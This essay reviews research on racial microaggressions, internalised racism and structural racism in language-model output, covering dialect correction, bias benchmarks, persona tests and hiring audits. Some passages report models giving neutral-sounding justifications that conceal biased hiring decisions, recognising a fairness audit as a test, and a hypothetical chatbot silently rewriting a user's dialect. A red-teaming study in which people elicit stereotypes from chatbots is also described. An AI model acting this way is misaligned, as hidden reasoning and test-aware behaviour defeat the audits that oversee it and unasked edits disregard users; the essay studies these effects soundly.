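A microassault is an explicit racial attack meant to hurt, such as a slur or the display of a swastika. A chatbot drafting a reply to a Korean classmate might call her an "Oriental", which is explicit, but the model does not intend to hurt her. The clearest case is therefore one where a user asks for the insult and then sends it. Emmer, Dorn and Mata (2023) note in *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* that some later researchers don't count microassaults as microaggressions because they are so overt.

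A microinsult is rude or insensitive and demeans someone's racial heritage, often without the speaker noticing. Sue and colleagues give the example of asking an employee of colour, "How did you get your job?" Suppose a Black surgeon wants help with a speech about her promotion, and the chatbot suggests thanking the hospital for its commitment to diversity. She hadn't mentioned diversity, and the suggestion implies that she didn't earn the promotion.

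A microinvalidation dismisses what a person of colour thinks, feels or has experienced. In one of Sue and colleagues' examples, a Latino couple describe poor service at a restaurant, and their white friends tell them not to be so oversensitive. A chatbot told the same story could reply that the waiter was probably just busy. That might be true, but the reply puts a guess above the account of the people who were there.

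### Slights built into a setting

Most microaggressions are interpersonal, meaning that one party says or does something to another. But Sue and colleagues also describe environmental microaggressions, which can occur without a speaker. If all of a university's buildings are named after upper-class white men, a Black student may conclude that people like her don't succeed there.

Software can produce microaggressions too. A writing assistant might underline "Oluwaseun" as a spelling mistake but not "Oliver", or offer ten cartoon avatars who are all white. The designer has to fix these problems by changing the dictionary or the pictures, because retraining the language model wouldn't help.

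Sue and colleagues also list overcrowded schools in communities of colour as environmental microaggressions. This stretches the idea too far, because overcrowding is neither brief nor minor. "Structural racism" describes it better.

### Lilienfeld's objections

Sue describes a flight he took with a Black colleague on a small, mostly empty plane. They had taken seats at the front when three white men boarded last and sat ahead of them. The flight attendant then asked Sue and his colleague to move to the back to balance the weight. Both concluded she had treated them as second-class citizens because of their race. When Sue challenged her, she was horrified and said she didn't see colour.

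Nobody can repeat the flight with white passengers in those two seats. Sue and colleagues argue that the people with less power are usually the best judges, partly because they have experienced many similar incidents and can see a pattern. The psychologist Lilienfeld accepts that subtle slights and insults exist but thinks this approach makes the concept too loose to test.

His first objection is that the definition is vague enough to produce contradictions. Researchers have counted it as a microaggression to ignore Asian American students' raised hands, but also to praise a student's analysis as "most articulate". They have counted withholding criticism from Black trainee therapists, but also criticising them too much. A developer who trained a tutoring chatbot to avoid everything researchers have counted might end up with a worse tutor, one that neither praises nor corrects Black pupils.

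Lilienfeld also objects to relying on the recipient's perception. Two people can hear the same remark and disagree about whether it was patronising or kind. Some researchers recruited only participants who already believed that subtle racism exists. People who are prone to negative emotions may both notice more slights and feel more distressed, which would produce a correlation even if the slights didn't cause the distress. Some of the listed events happen to everyone. Taxis also pass white people, so a researcher needs to know whether they pass Black people more often.

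His third objection is that almost all the studies he reviewed measured slights and mental health at the same time, so they couldn't show which came first or whether one caused the other. He recommends dropping the word "microaggression" and halting training programmes based on it until the research improves.

### The replies and the evidence of harm

Williams (2020), in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact*, replies that the term is well defined, and that studies link microaggressions to prejudice in those who commit them and to the mental health of those who receive them. According to Emmer and colleagues, she thinks Lilienfeld leaves out the social context. Williams defines microaggressions as deniable acts of racism that reinforce harmful stereotypes and unequal social norms. This removes some of the contradictions, since surprise that a Black student wrote a good analysis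 counts as a slight but praise for the analysis doesn't. But her definition doesn't settle what happened on the plane, because the attendant's request fits either explanation.

Newer research answers some of Lilienfeld's points. Emmer and colleagues cite one study in which potential targets and people who express microaggressions largely agreed about what counts as one, and another in which microaggressions predicted poorer mental health even after the researchers controlled for neuroticism. Controlling for neuroticism only partly answers Lilienfeld, whose concern is a broader trait that includes a tendency to feel victimised. In a second reply, *Psychology Cannot Afford to Ignore the Many Harms Caused by Microaggressions*, Williams points to studies that followed people over time. These are better evidence of what came first, but they measured everyday discrimination, which includes overt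 racism.

Lui and Quezada (2019), in *Associations Between Microaggression and Adjustment Outcomes*, combined 72 samples totaling 18,718 participants. Microaggressions had a correlation of 0.20 with poorer adjustment, such as stress or depression (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.23), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in adjustment between people. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but only one sample was experimental, and very few studies checked whether microaggressions had an effect beyond that of overt discrimination. The correlation was stronger for microassaults than for microinsults and microinvalidations. This counts against Sue's claim that subtle racism does far more damage than overt racism, although correlational evidence can't settle the question.

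Emmer and colleagues combined 73 studies in which researchers randomly assigned people to a discrimination condition or a comparison condition, so their results are better evidence of causation. They report effects in standard deviations, and a negative number means worse mental health.

| Experiments | Effect on mental health |
|---|---|
| All | −0.30 |
| Racism only | −0.32 |
| A single event | −0.25 |
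| Pervasive discrimination | −0.55 |

An effect of −0.25 means that about 60% of the comparison group felt better than the average person in the discrimination group, where 50% would mean no effect. For pervasive discrimination, the figure is about 71%.

These experiments covered discrimination in general, including overt kinds, and mostly measured short-term reactions in young, educated women. Those on "pervasive" discrimination led participants to see discrimination against their group as frequent, rather than exposing them to repeated slights. Ethical limits also keep the discrimination in experiments mild, so Emmer and colleagues think the effects outside the laboratory are probably larger.

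The research is therefore good evidence that discrimination causes distress, but weaker evidence of how much of that distress comes from subtle slights. It also concerns slights by people, and a slight from a chatbot might hurt less because nobody meant it, or more because the user expected software to be neutral.

### Correcting a user's dialect

The most relevant test of current behaviour concerns African American English (AAE). In July 2026, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reported an experiment on six open models, including versions of Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1. The researchers took tweets in AAE and standard English versions of the same tweets, and split each into an opening and an ending. They then measured whether each model gave a higher probability to the AAE ending or the standard English one.

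Across the whole collection, all six models assigned higher probability on average to standard English endings, even after openings in African American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six assigned higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

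This may be partly because Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the standard English version in each pair, and language models generally predict machine-written text easily. The results were also less uniform when the researchers asked the models to choose an ending. After AAE openings, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, a DeepSeek model was close to 50%, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time. But on a separate set of 2,000 pairs, Gemma 3 chose AAE only 42.9% of the time, so its 63.4% result is weak evidence that it favors the dialect.

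Whether such a preference leads to a microinvalidation depends on what the user asked for. Suppose a Black woman asks a chatbot to shorten a message to her cousin, and it also changes "ain't nobody got time for that" to "no one has time for that". She did not ask for a change of dialect. The original was correct in AAE, but the change implies that it was a mistake. The July paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

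Arguably, it isn't a slight, because standard English is a reasonable default. Some users want standard English, especially for a job application, and the paper also cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. A model that imitates the dialect without being asked can also cause offence. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* found that models' attempts at the dialect tended to include stereotypes about how African Americans grow up.

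These are good reasons for a chatbot to *reply* in standard English, but they don't justify rewriting the message to the cousin. Changing someone's own words without being asked can fairly be called a microaggression, particularly if the chatbot doesn't mention the change. "Microinvalidation" may be the wrong label, though, because Sue and colleagues list treating a group's way of communicating as abnormal under microinsults. The experiment tested endings rather than edits, so it doesn't show how often chatbots make such changes.

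Models can preserve the dialect without caricaturing it. The researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to favour AAE, which raised the share of matching endings by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers on the research team then compared continuations of 200 openings without knowing which came from the adjusted models. They judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the original in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the adjusted versions as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the originals.

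### A Japanese benchmark built on the concept

Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, used Sue's concept to design inter-JBBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Japan. Two sociologists and a computer scientist chose situations where microaggressions are likely, such as renting a home or dealing with a noisy neighbour. The people in the questions differ in nationality, race, gender, income or other traits.

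Each question comes in two versions. In one, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". A model that instead picks the foreigner as the noisy neighbour may be relying on a stereotype. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer. In December 2024, Yanaka and colleagues tested GPT-4o and several versions of Swallow, a Japanese model. They repeated the test with a prompt that warned against social bias. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

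| Model | Answer missing | Answer missing, with warning | Answer given | Answer given, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 99.9% | 57.9% | 68.9% |
| Swallow 70B, post-trained | 85.3% | 91.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Swallow 70B, base | 29.2% | 56.0% | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Swallow 8B, post-trained | 34.9% | 52.0% | 63.9% | 57.5% |
| Swallow 8B, base | 31.0% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 39.8% |

GPT-4o almost never guessed, but it did badly when the text gave the answer. On questions about social etiquette, it was right only 22.1% of the time. The warning made every Swallow model better at recognising missing information but worse at using the information it had. A chatbot that behaves this way could avoid stereotyping a foreign tenant but still fail to help her read her contract.

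The scores provide little information about racial microaggressions. Accuracy counts a wrong guess about the foreigner and a wrong guess about the Japanese neighbour as the same error. Yanaka and colleagues' detailed analysis is mostly about gender, and they acknowledge having too few questions for each combination of traits to run statistical tests.

### Why toxicity classifiers miss them

Toxicity detectors such as Perspective miss a lot of polite racism, partly because they rely too much on swear words and slurs, as Gehman and colleagues point out. *#ContextMatters* (2021) observes that many microaggressions even use positive language, like the surgeon's speech, which contains only thanks.

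Measuring whether a text sounds positive doesn't reveal stereotypes either. In the study of models' attempts at AAE, the stereotyped texts were more positive than those written by people. Penn State describes a similar case, in which a chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love and natural hair care. A real woman might well mention any of these, so the stereotype becomes visible only across many such characters.

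Better training helps classifiers somewhat. *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity* (2020) raised a classifier's detection rate for veiled offences, which include microaggressions and code words, from 1% to as much as 51%. That classifier is old, and a current language model would probably do better. But no grader can tell whether "You speak good English" is a microaggression without knowing whether the person addressed began learning last year or was born in Ohio.

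In *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) explain that moderation systems often miss remarks such as "You're too pretty for a Black girl" but remove posts by Black users who describe hearing them. They collected 2,000 microaggressions and 1,264 descriptions of hearing them, checked the labels with Black participants, and trained a classifier that told the two apart with 95.4% accuracy. This could help a chatbot's filter avoid silencing users who describe racism. However, the test included no ordinary chatbot answers, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would distinguish microaggressions from them.

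### Repetition across conversations

One conversation is rarely enough to tell whether a chatbot has a good reason to ask where someone's family is "originally" from. The question may be relevant, for example, if the user is asking about an old family recipe. But suppose the chatbot asks it in 3% of conversations with users named Nguyen and 0.5% of similar conversations with users named Miller. Someone who starts ten conversations a week would get the question about 16 times a year if named Nguyen and about three times if named Miller. Over a million conversations with users named Nguyen, the chatbot would ask it 25,000 more times than it would at the Miller rate.

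The total shows how widely the problem spreads, but any cumulative effect on a person depends on how many slights they receive, from people as well as software. Emmer and colleagues cite a study in which Black American adolescents reported more than five instances of racial discrimination a day. A chatbot's remark may be trivial by itself and still add to that number. A model may also be harder to avoid than a tactless colleague, because many different products may use it.

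Repetition also makes the slight easier to detect. On the plane, Sue could draw on a lifetime of similar incidents, while the attendant saw only one request. With a chatbot, the company may have the broader evidence, in records of millions of conversations, while each user sees only her own. The company can also answer Lilienfeld's question about how often the same thing happens to everyone else by repeating a conversation with only the name changed.

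## Internalised racism and the people who read model output

A company can find slights in its chatbot's output by repeating conversations with only the name changed. This test can't detect internalised racism, because that consists of what readers believe about themselves.

Researchers measure internalised racism by asking people about their beliefs and feelings. In one questionnaire, quoted in PsyPost's *Study links internalized racism to increased suicidal thoughts in Asian Americans*, respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "I sometimes wish I weren't Asian" and "Asians are less physically attractive than whites." Nobody could sensibly score a text this way. As with the reference letter, a text can contribute to internalised racism only if the reader comes to believe it.

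Stereotype threat, a different effect, is the pressure people feel from knowing that a negative stereotype exists about their group. It can lower their performance even if they think the stereotype is false. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, give the example of women who do worse on a maths test after being reminded of the stereotype that women are bad at maths. Psychologists disagree about how large and reliable the effect is.

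AI researchers also use "internalise" in another sense. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) says that models "internalize socio-cognitive associations", meaning that they have learned to link groups with traits. Jones uses the term to mean that members of a stigmatised race come to accept demeaning messages about their own race. A model can't do this because it doesn't belong to such a race.

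### From a chatbot's answer to a person's self-belief

Suppose a Latina pupil often asks a chatbot for short stories about school, and the weakest student in them is usually called Maria. For the stories to harm her through internalised racism, she must read enough of them to absorb the pattern (exposure), take it as a fair picture of Latina girls (credibility) and believe that it applies to her (acceptance). That belief must then harm her, for example by discouraging her from taking a hard course or making her depressed.

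Researchers have good evidence about what models write, and about how internalised racism is associated with health. They know much less about how often readers find the stories credible and accept the message about themselves, so the total harm is very hard to estimate. If 10,000 pupils read such stories, half find them credible and 2% of those accept the message, the stories affect 100 pupils. If only 0.1% accept it, the stories affect five. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

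Racist output can also harm readers who don't accept it. Emmer and colleagues combined experiments on discrimination and found that the largest immediate effects were on outcomes such as anger and hostility, and people can be angry at a message because they reject it.

### Who gets to be the star student

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories about Americans from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, which newer models have long since replaced. The prompts covered learning, work and love (which included friends and siblings), and none mentioned race. Half the prompts put one character in a stronger position than another, such as a star student mentoring a struggling one. The rest asked for characters without that imbalance, such as a student who excels in science.

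The researchers estimated each character's race from the first name, using records of real people. They then used the prompts without a power difference to calculate a representation ratio:

representation ratio = group's share of characters / group's share of the population

White characters had median ratios of about 1.25 in stories about learning and 1.34 in stories about work. The medians for other racial groups ranged from 0.22 to 0.66. The lowest was for Middle Eastern and North African characters in stories about work, who appeared about a fifth as often as expected from their share of the population. The models produced no names strongly associated with Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. The term "Native American", when it appeared, was usually a historical topic for a class to study.

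For the other half of the prompts, they calculated a subordination ratio:

subordination ratio = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. The table applies the same idea to individual names in the stories about learning, across all five models.

| Name (most associated group) | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
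|---|---|---|---|
| Maria (Latina) | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan (Latino) | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal (Black) | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Ahmed (Middle Eastern or North African) | 0 | 134 | – |
| Priya (Asian) | 52 | 21 | 0.4 |
| Amari (Black) | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Sarah (White) | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John (White) | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |

The struggling student was called Maria in about 18% of these 75,000 stories. In one by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, even though Spanish is her native language.

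The roles also varied with gender and setting. Asian women had a median subordination ratio of 3.75 in stories about work and 0.45 in stories about learning, where Asian men had a ratio of 7.70. Amari and Priya appeared as star students only in stories by PaLM 2.

Shieh and colleagues' headline claim is that the models were "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters. The largest ratio, about 1,309, is for male Latino students in Claude 2.0's stories and counts only names strongly associated with the group. Such ratios are unstable when the dominant role is rare. Twelve more star students called Juan among the 75,000 stories would halve the ratio for that name, from 184 to 92. The direction of the disparity is much more reliable, since characters from racial minorities appeared more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting,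 race and gender, while White characters did so in one of 30.

Newer models may have the same problem. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, a 2025 test of simulated personas, found signs that models still treat Hispanic people as perpetual foreigners, no matter how long their families have lived in a country.

Shieh and colleagues did not study how people react to the stories. In *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, they argue that the names could trigger stereotype threat without readers noticing. But they base this on psychology experiments with lists of words such as "kimono" and "wok", which are very different from a story with a happy ending.

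### When a model answers as a member of a group

Some model output reads like an expression of internalised racism. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that takes on the persona of a Black person and then declines to answer a question because it requires knowledge of maths. The model is applying a stereotype to a character that a new instruction can replace at once, whereas a person who said this might be expressing a belief about herself.

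Gupta and colleagues assigned 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5 and tested it on 24 sets of questions in subjects from physics to law. They also tested GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-2-70b-chat and a later version of ChatGPT-3.5 with 12 of the personas. In the main experiment, the physically disabled persona scored 33% lower on average than the able-bodied one. Race had a smaller effect. The African persona did significantly worse than a plain "human" persona on four of the 24 sets, and the Caucasian persona showed no significant drop overall.

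The other models varied widely. In the later version of ChatGPT-3.5, at least one pair of racial personas differed significantly on 23 of the 24 sets, but GPT-4-Turbo showed no significant overall drop for any racial persona. Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypical assumptions made little difference.

The instructions may have encouraged the stereotyping. One was to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which prompts the model to guess what an African person knows. That doesn't excuse wrong guesses, but a model might make fewer if the user only asked it to speak as a character.

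Cao and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, using tasks that require a series of actions. Race mattered most in a card game. These are the models' scores, in per cent:

| Model | No persona | Black | White | From Africa | From America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 45.8 | 37.9 | 45.5 | 49.6 |

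DeepSeek-V3's results fit a racist stereotype, but the White persona did worse than the Black one in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3. Cao and colleagues say the shifts may reflect stereotypes. A simpler explanation for the latter two models is that an irrelevant identity interferes with the task. In database tasks, racial personas changed scores by less than three points.

Results from other recent tests are also mixed. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found inconsistent effects for racial personas and drew no firm conclusion about stereotypes. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) varied the user's identity instead of the model's. On some tasks, the gap between Black and White users changed direction depending on whether the prompt stated race or implied it through earlier conversation. The frontier models in *Do Language Models Understand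 Igbo Culture?* (2026) varied by at most 0.8 percentage points between personas such as a professor and a widowed woman, though this is weak evidence about race.

The newer evidence doesn't show that models consistently reason worse when playing members of racial minorities. When they do, a reader may not notice the stereotype, because most of the errors don't look like bias. For the racial personas in Gupta and colleagues' main experiment, open refusals made up less than 11% of the errors, and the rest were ordinary wrong answers. A Black pupil whose chatbot plays a Black mentor might just see a mentor who is bad at maths.

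### What happened to people who read stereotypes about themselves

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing credibility and acceptance. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans look down on as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Developers use this kind of deliberate attack, called red-teaming, to find faults in a model. Participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

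They also completed questionnaires immediately before and after the task. The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the measure described earlier for dialect ratings.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expecting others to look down on the group | Rose | 0.71 |
| Overall esteem for the group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Feeling like a worthy member of the group | Fell | 0.61 |
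| Belief that others value the group | Fell | 0.49 |
| Own regard for the group | No significant change | – |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |

The participants became more convinced that other people despised their group. That differs from despising it themselves, and the two measures closest to internalisation, their own regard for the group and their personal self-esteem, did not change significantly. They also felt less worthy as members, which is more worrying. But with only 20 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change, and the fall in overall group esteem was barely significant (p = 0.049).

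The interviews provide better evidence on credibility. One participant said that a chatbot's answer felt like "the whole world" speaking, because its data reflects society, and that this made the message easy to internalise. A rude stranger is easier to dismiss because he speaks only for himself. Another participant felt helpless when a chatbot presented discrimination as an unchangeable fact.

Some participants felt proud of exposing the bias, and others took comfort when a chatbot refused to insult them. Most were willing to take part again. But researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20, whose reactions included shame and passive acceptance of what the chatbot wrote.

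The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the stereotypes from the effect of a tiring task that required participants to write hostile prompts about themselves. An ordinary user would see far fewer stereotypes in 45 minutes, but might use a chatbot for years. The stigma was also about education, and nobody knows whether racist output would have the same effects.

### Internalised racism and health

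The largest body of evidence concerns people who already hold such beliefs. James, Bowling and colleagues combined 149 studies with 38,650 participants in *Internalized racism, stress, and health* (2025). They found these correlations with internalised racism:

| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Poor mental health | 0.23 |
| Psychological stress | 0.18 |
| Behaviour that harms health | 0.16 |
| Biological signs of stress | 0.10 |
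| Poor physical health | 0.09 |
| Good mental health | −0.19 |
| Good physical health | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.23 is modest. If internalised racism and poor mental health both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average internalised racism would have worse-than-average mental health, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, gender and ethnic group, only the links with psychological stress and poor mental health remained significant. They also found mixed evidence of publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

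Internalised racism is linked about as strongly with lower self-esteem. A second meta-analysis, *Internalized racism and personal self-esteem among ethnoracial minoritized groups* (2025), by James, Yu and colleagues, found a correlation of −0.22 across 54 samples.

These correlations don't establish that internalised racism causes poor health. All 54 samples in the self-esteem analysis came from one-off surveys, and someone who is already depressed may be more ready to believe bad things about herself. The first meta-analysis supports a model in which internalised racism and health affect each other. Another reason for caution is that an older review, *Racism as a Determinant of Health*, found weaker links between reported experiences of racism and mental health in studies that followed people over time than in one-off surveys.

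Sanders, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Internalized Racism and Mental Health*, suggest that collective racial self-esteem, or pride in one's racial group, could reduce the distress that goes with internalised racism. If so, chatbot output that lowers people's pride in their group could leave them more vulnerable to demeaning messages from elsewhere.

There is less evidence about aspirations. Shieh and colleagues cite research in which stereotyped cues reduced people's motivation to pursue careers, but stereotype threat could have this effect even on people who don't accept the stereotype.

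None of these studies measured internalised racism before and after people used a chatbot. A direct test could give one group of pupils a chatbot's usual stories and another group stories that divide strong and weak roles equally among racial groups. Neither group would read anything worse than the chatbot already produces. Researchers would need about 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in internalised racism, and they would probably have to follow the pupils for months.

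## Institutional and structural racism when models feed decisions

A model that ranks job applicants can keep someone from getting an interview even if she never sees its output, whereas a chatbot's stories can lower a pupil's opinion of herself only if she reads them.

### Where the two terms come from

In *Black Power* (1967), Kwame Ture (then known as Stokely Carmichael) and Hamilton distinguished individual racism from institutional racism. Their example of individual racism was the bombing of a Black church in Birmingham, Alabama, by white terrorists. It killed children, and most people deplored it. In the same city, 500 Black babies died each year for lack of proper food, shelter and medical facilities, which Ture and Hamilton attributed to institutional racism. Institutional racism is harder to trace to particular people. It comes from "established and respected forces in the society",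 so the public condemns it much less.

They used the term more broadly than most people do now, to cover the acts of a whole white community, including slumlords, loan sharks and estate agents. They also tied it to a purpose, defining racism as basing decisions on race in order to keep a group subordinate.

In 1999, a British public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson reported on how London's police had investigated the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager. Its report defined institutional racism as an organisation's collective failure to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. This definition is narrower than the earlier one because it applies to a single organisation. It also doesn't require a purpose, since the failure can come from unwitting prejudice, ignorance or thoughtlessness.

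Ture and Hamilton's Birmingham example is closer to what public-health researchers now call structural racism. *Structural racism and health inequities in the USA* (2017) defines it as all the means by which a society encourages racial discrimination through "mutually reinforcing systems", including schools, housing, jobs, lending, medicine and the courts. Bailey, Feldman and Bassett (2021) point out in *How Structural Racism Works* that the term has no official definition, but they find that all the available definitions trace racism to laws, rules and practices as well as to private prejudice.

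An organisation can end institutional racism by changing its own routines, but structural racism is harder to end because many institutions produce it together. One institution's results become the next one's starting point, so reforming any single institution leaves much of the inequality in place.

### One firm's hiring screen, then a whole trade's

Suppose a firm that employs electricians starts using a language model to screen applications, and the model passes 50% of white applicants and 45% of equally qualified Black applicants. This is institutional racism, and the firm may never notice it. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in US employment law, a group's selection rate counts as initial evidence of unfair impact if it falls below 80% of the majority group's rate. The Black applicants' rate is 90% of the white applicants' rate, so the gap would not count as initial evidence under this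 rule.

A rejected applicant can still try the other nine firms. The table shows how many of 10,000 applicants of each race get no interview after applying to all ten firms. The first two rows assume that each firm decides independently.

| Screening in the trade | White applicants with no interview | Black applicants with no interview |
|---|---|---|
| One firm has the biased screen, nine are fair | 10 | 11 |
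| All ten have separate screens with the same bias | 10 | 25 |
| All ten use one screen, which always gives the same answer | 5,000 | 5,500 |

The gap at each biased firm is five percentage points in every row, but in the last row, firm after firm rejects the same people. Real industries fall somewhere in between, because employers want different things but often agree on which applications look weak.

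The damage so far is institutional racism, repeated ten times. It becomes structural when other institutions pass it on. Applicants who can't enter the trade don't gain experience, so an employer in the next city who requires two years' experience turns them down under a rule that applies equally to everyone. Lower incomes then affect housing and schooling, as in the reference-letter example, partly because American schools depend on local property taxes. *Systemic And Structural Racism* lists this dependence among its examples. Replacing the hiring model at that point would help later applicants, but the earlier ones would still lack the years of work they missed.

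### Hiring audits and why they disagree

Researchers test hiring models much as they have long tested human employers, by submitting matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, June 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles built for real entry-level job adverts. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. Results for seven of the 14 models are shown here.

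| Model and release date | "Yes" answers | White advantage (percentage points) | Pairs with "yes" only for the white name | Pairs with "yes" only for the Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 |
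| Grok-4.1-fast, November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

The oldest model favoured white names, and all 13 later models leaned towards Black names. The lean was clear in seven, marginal in two and too small to distinguish from zero in four. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but the older generation consists of one model.

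Other audits have found bias against Black applicants, especially men. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models from 2024 or earlier score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower than equally qualified white men. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, these differences would lower Black men's chances of an interview by 1.4 percentage points and raise Black women's by 1.7.

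Averaging over gender hides most of the gap between Black and white men. The average Black candidate scored only about 0.07 points below the average white one, less than a quarter of that gap. Gao and colleagues report race gaps for men and women combined, so a gap near zero could conceal a penalty for Black men and an advantage for Black women.

Three models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). The researchers gave the models the same résumés under different names for a particular job, as Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* explains. The 85% figure measures how often white-associated names ranked higher, not by how much. All three were embedding models, which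 convert text into lists of numbers so that software can match a résumé to a job advert. They don't write answers, and they may not have had the post-training that chatbots get.

When audits find the opposite bias, researchers usually suspect post-training. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Like Törnberg, they suspected that developers had overcorrected.

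Bias also depends on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they used simple prompts that warned against discrimination. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models gave neutral-sounding justifications for these decisions, so a manager who read them would not have spotted the bias.

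Removing the names didn't solve the problem, because models could infer race from membership of an alumni network at Morehouse College, where most students are Black. A college also signals prestige and region, so Karvonen and Marks tested more directly whether the models were responding to race. Using a different set of texts, they found the direction in each open model's internal activity that separated Black from white candidates, then moved the activity for every candidate to the midpoint along that direction. This usually cut the gaps to under 1%, which suggests that the models were responding to race.

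The wording of a job advert can also hurt non-White applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote 20 pairs of job adverts with the same titles. One version welcomed under-represented candidates, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six small open models gave non-White candidates lower recommendation scores for the second version. The effect sizes ran from 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every score in one set is below every score in the other. When the models played job seekers, the second version also made non-White characters less willing to apply. The prompts stated each candidate's race outright, which few applications do, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that this label was the main driver of the effect. Still, the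 test shows how a personnel department could routinely discriminate by pasting the same phrase into every advert.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the test with the newest models, found almost no racial differences. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asking them to rate applicants from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank them in groups of four. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names and were accepted 0.2 percentage points less often, against a base acceptance rate of 56%. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

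A null result is informative only if the test could have found a gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in some of the rankings. Their method reliably recovered the large ones but not the smallest. They also worried that models might recognise the test. When shown four identical applications with different names, the models always returned a tie, and in 89% of cases they described the request in their own words as a fairness or bias test. When the applications differed in quality, only 2% of the models' descriptions mentioned such a test, and the rankings still showed no reliable racial gap.

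Vohra and Ravikiran nearly produced a false finding because Black names were attached to weaker applications in one part of their experiment. Those applications averaged 2.96 in the main test, against 3.39 for the others. After a change in the wording of the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

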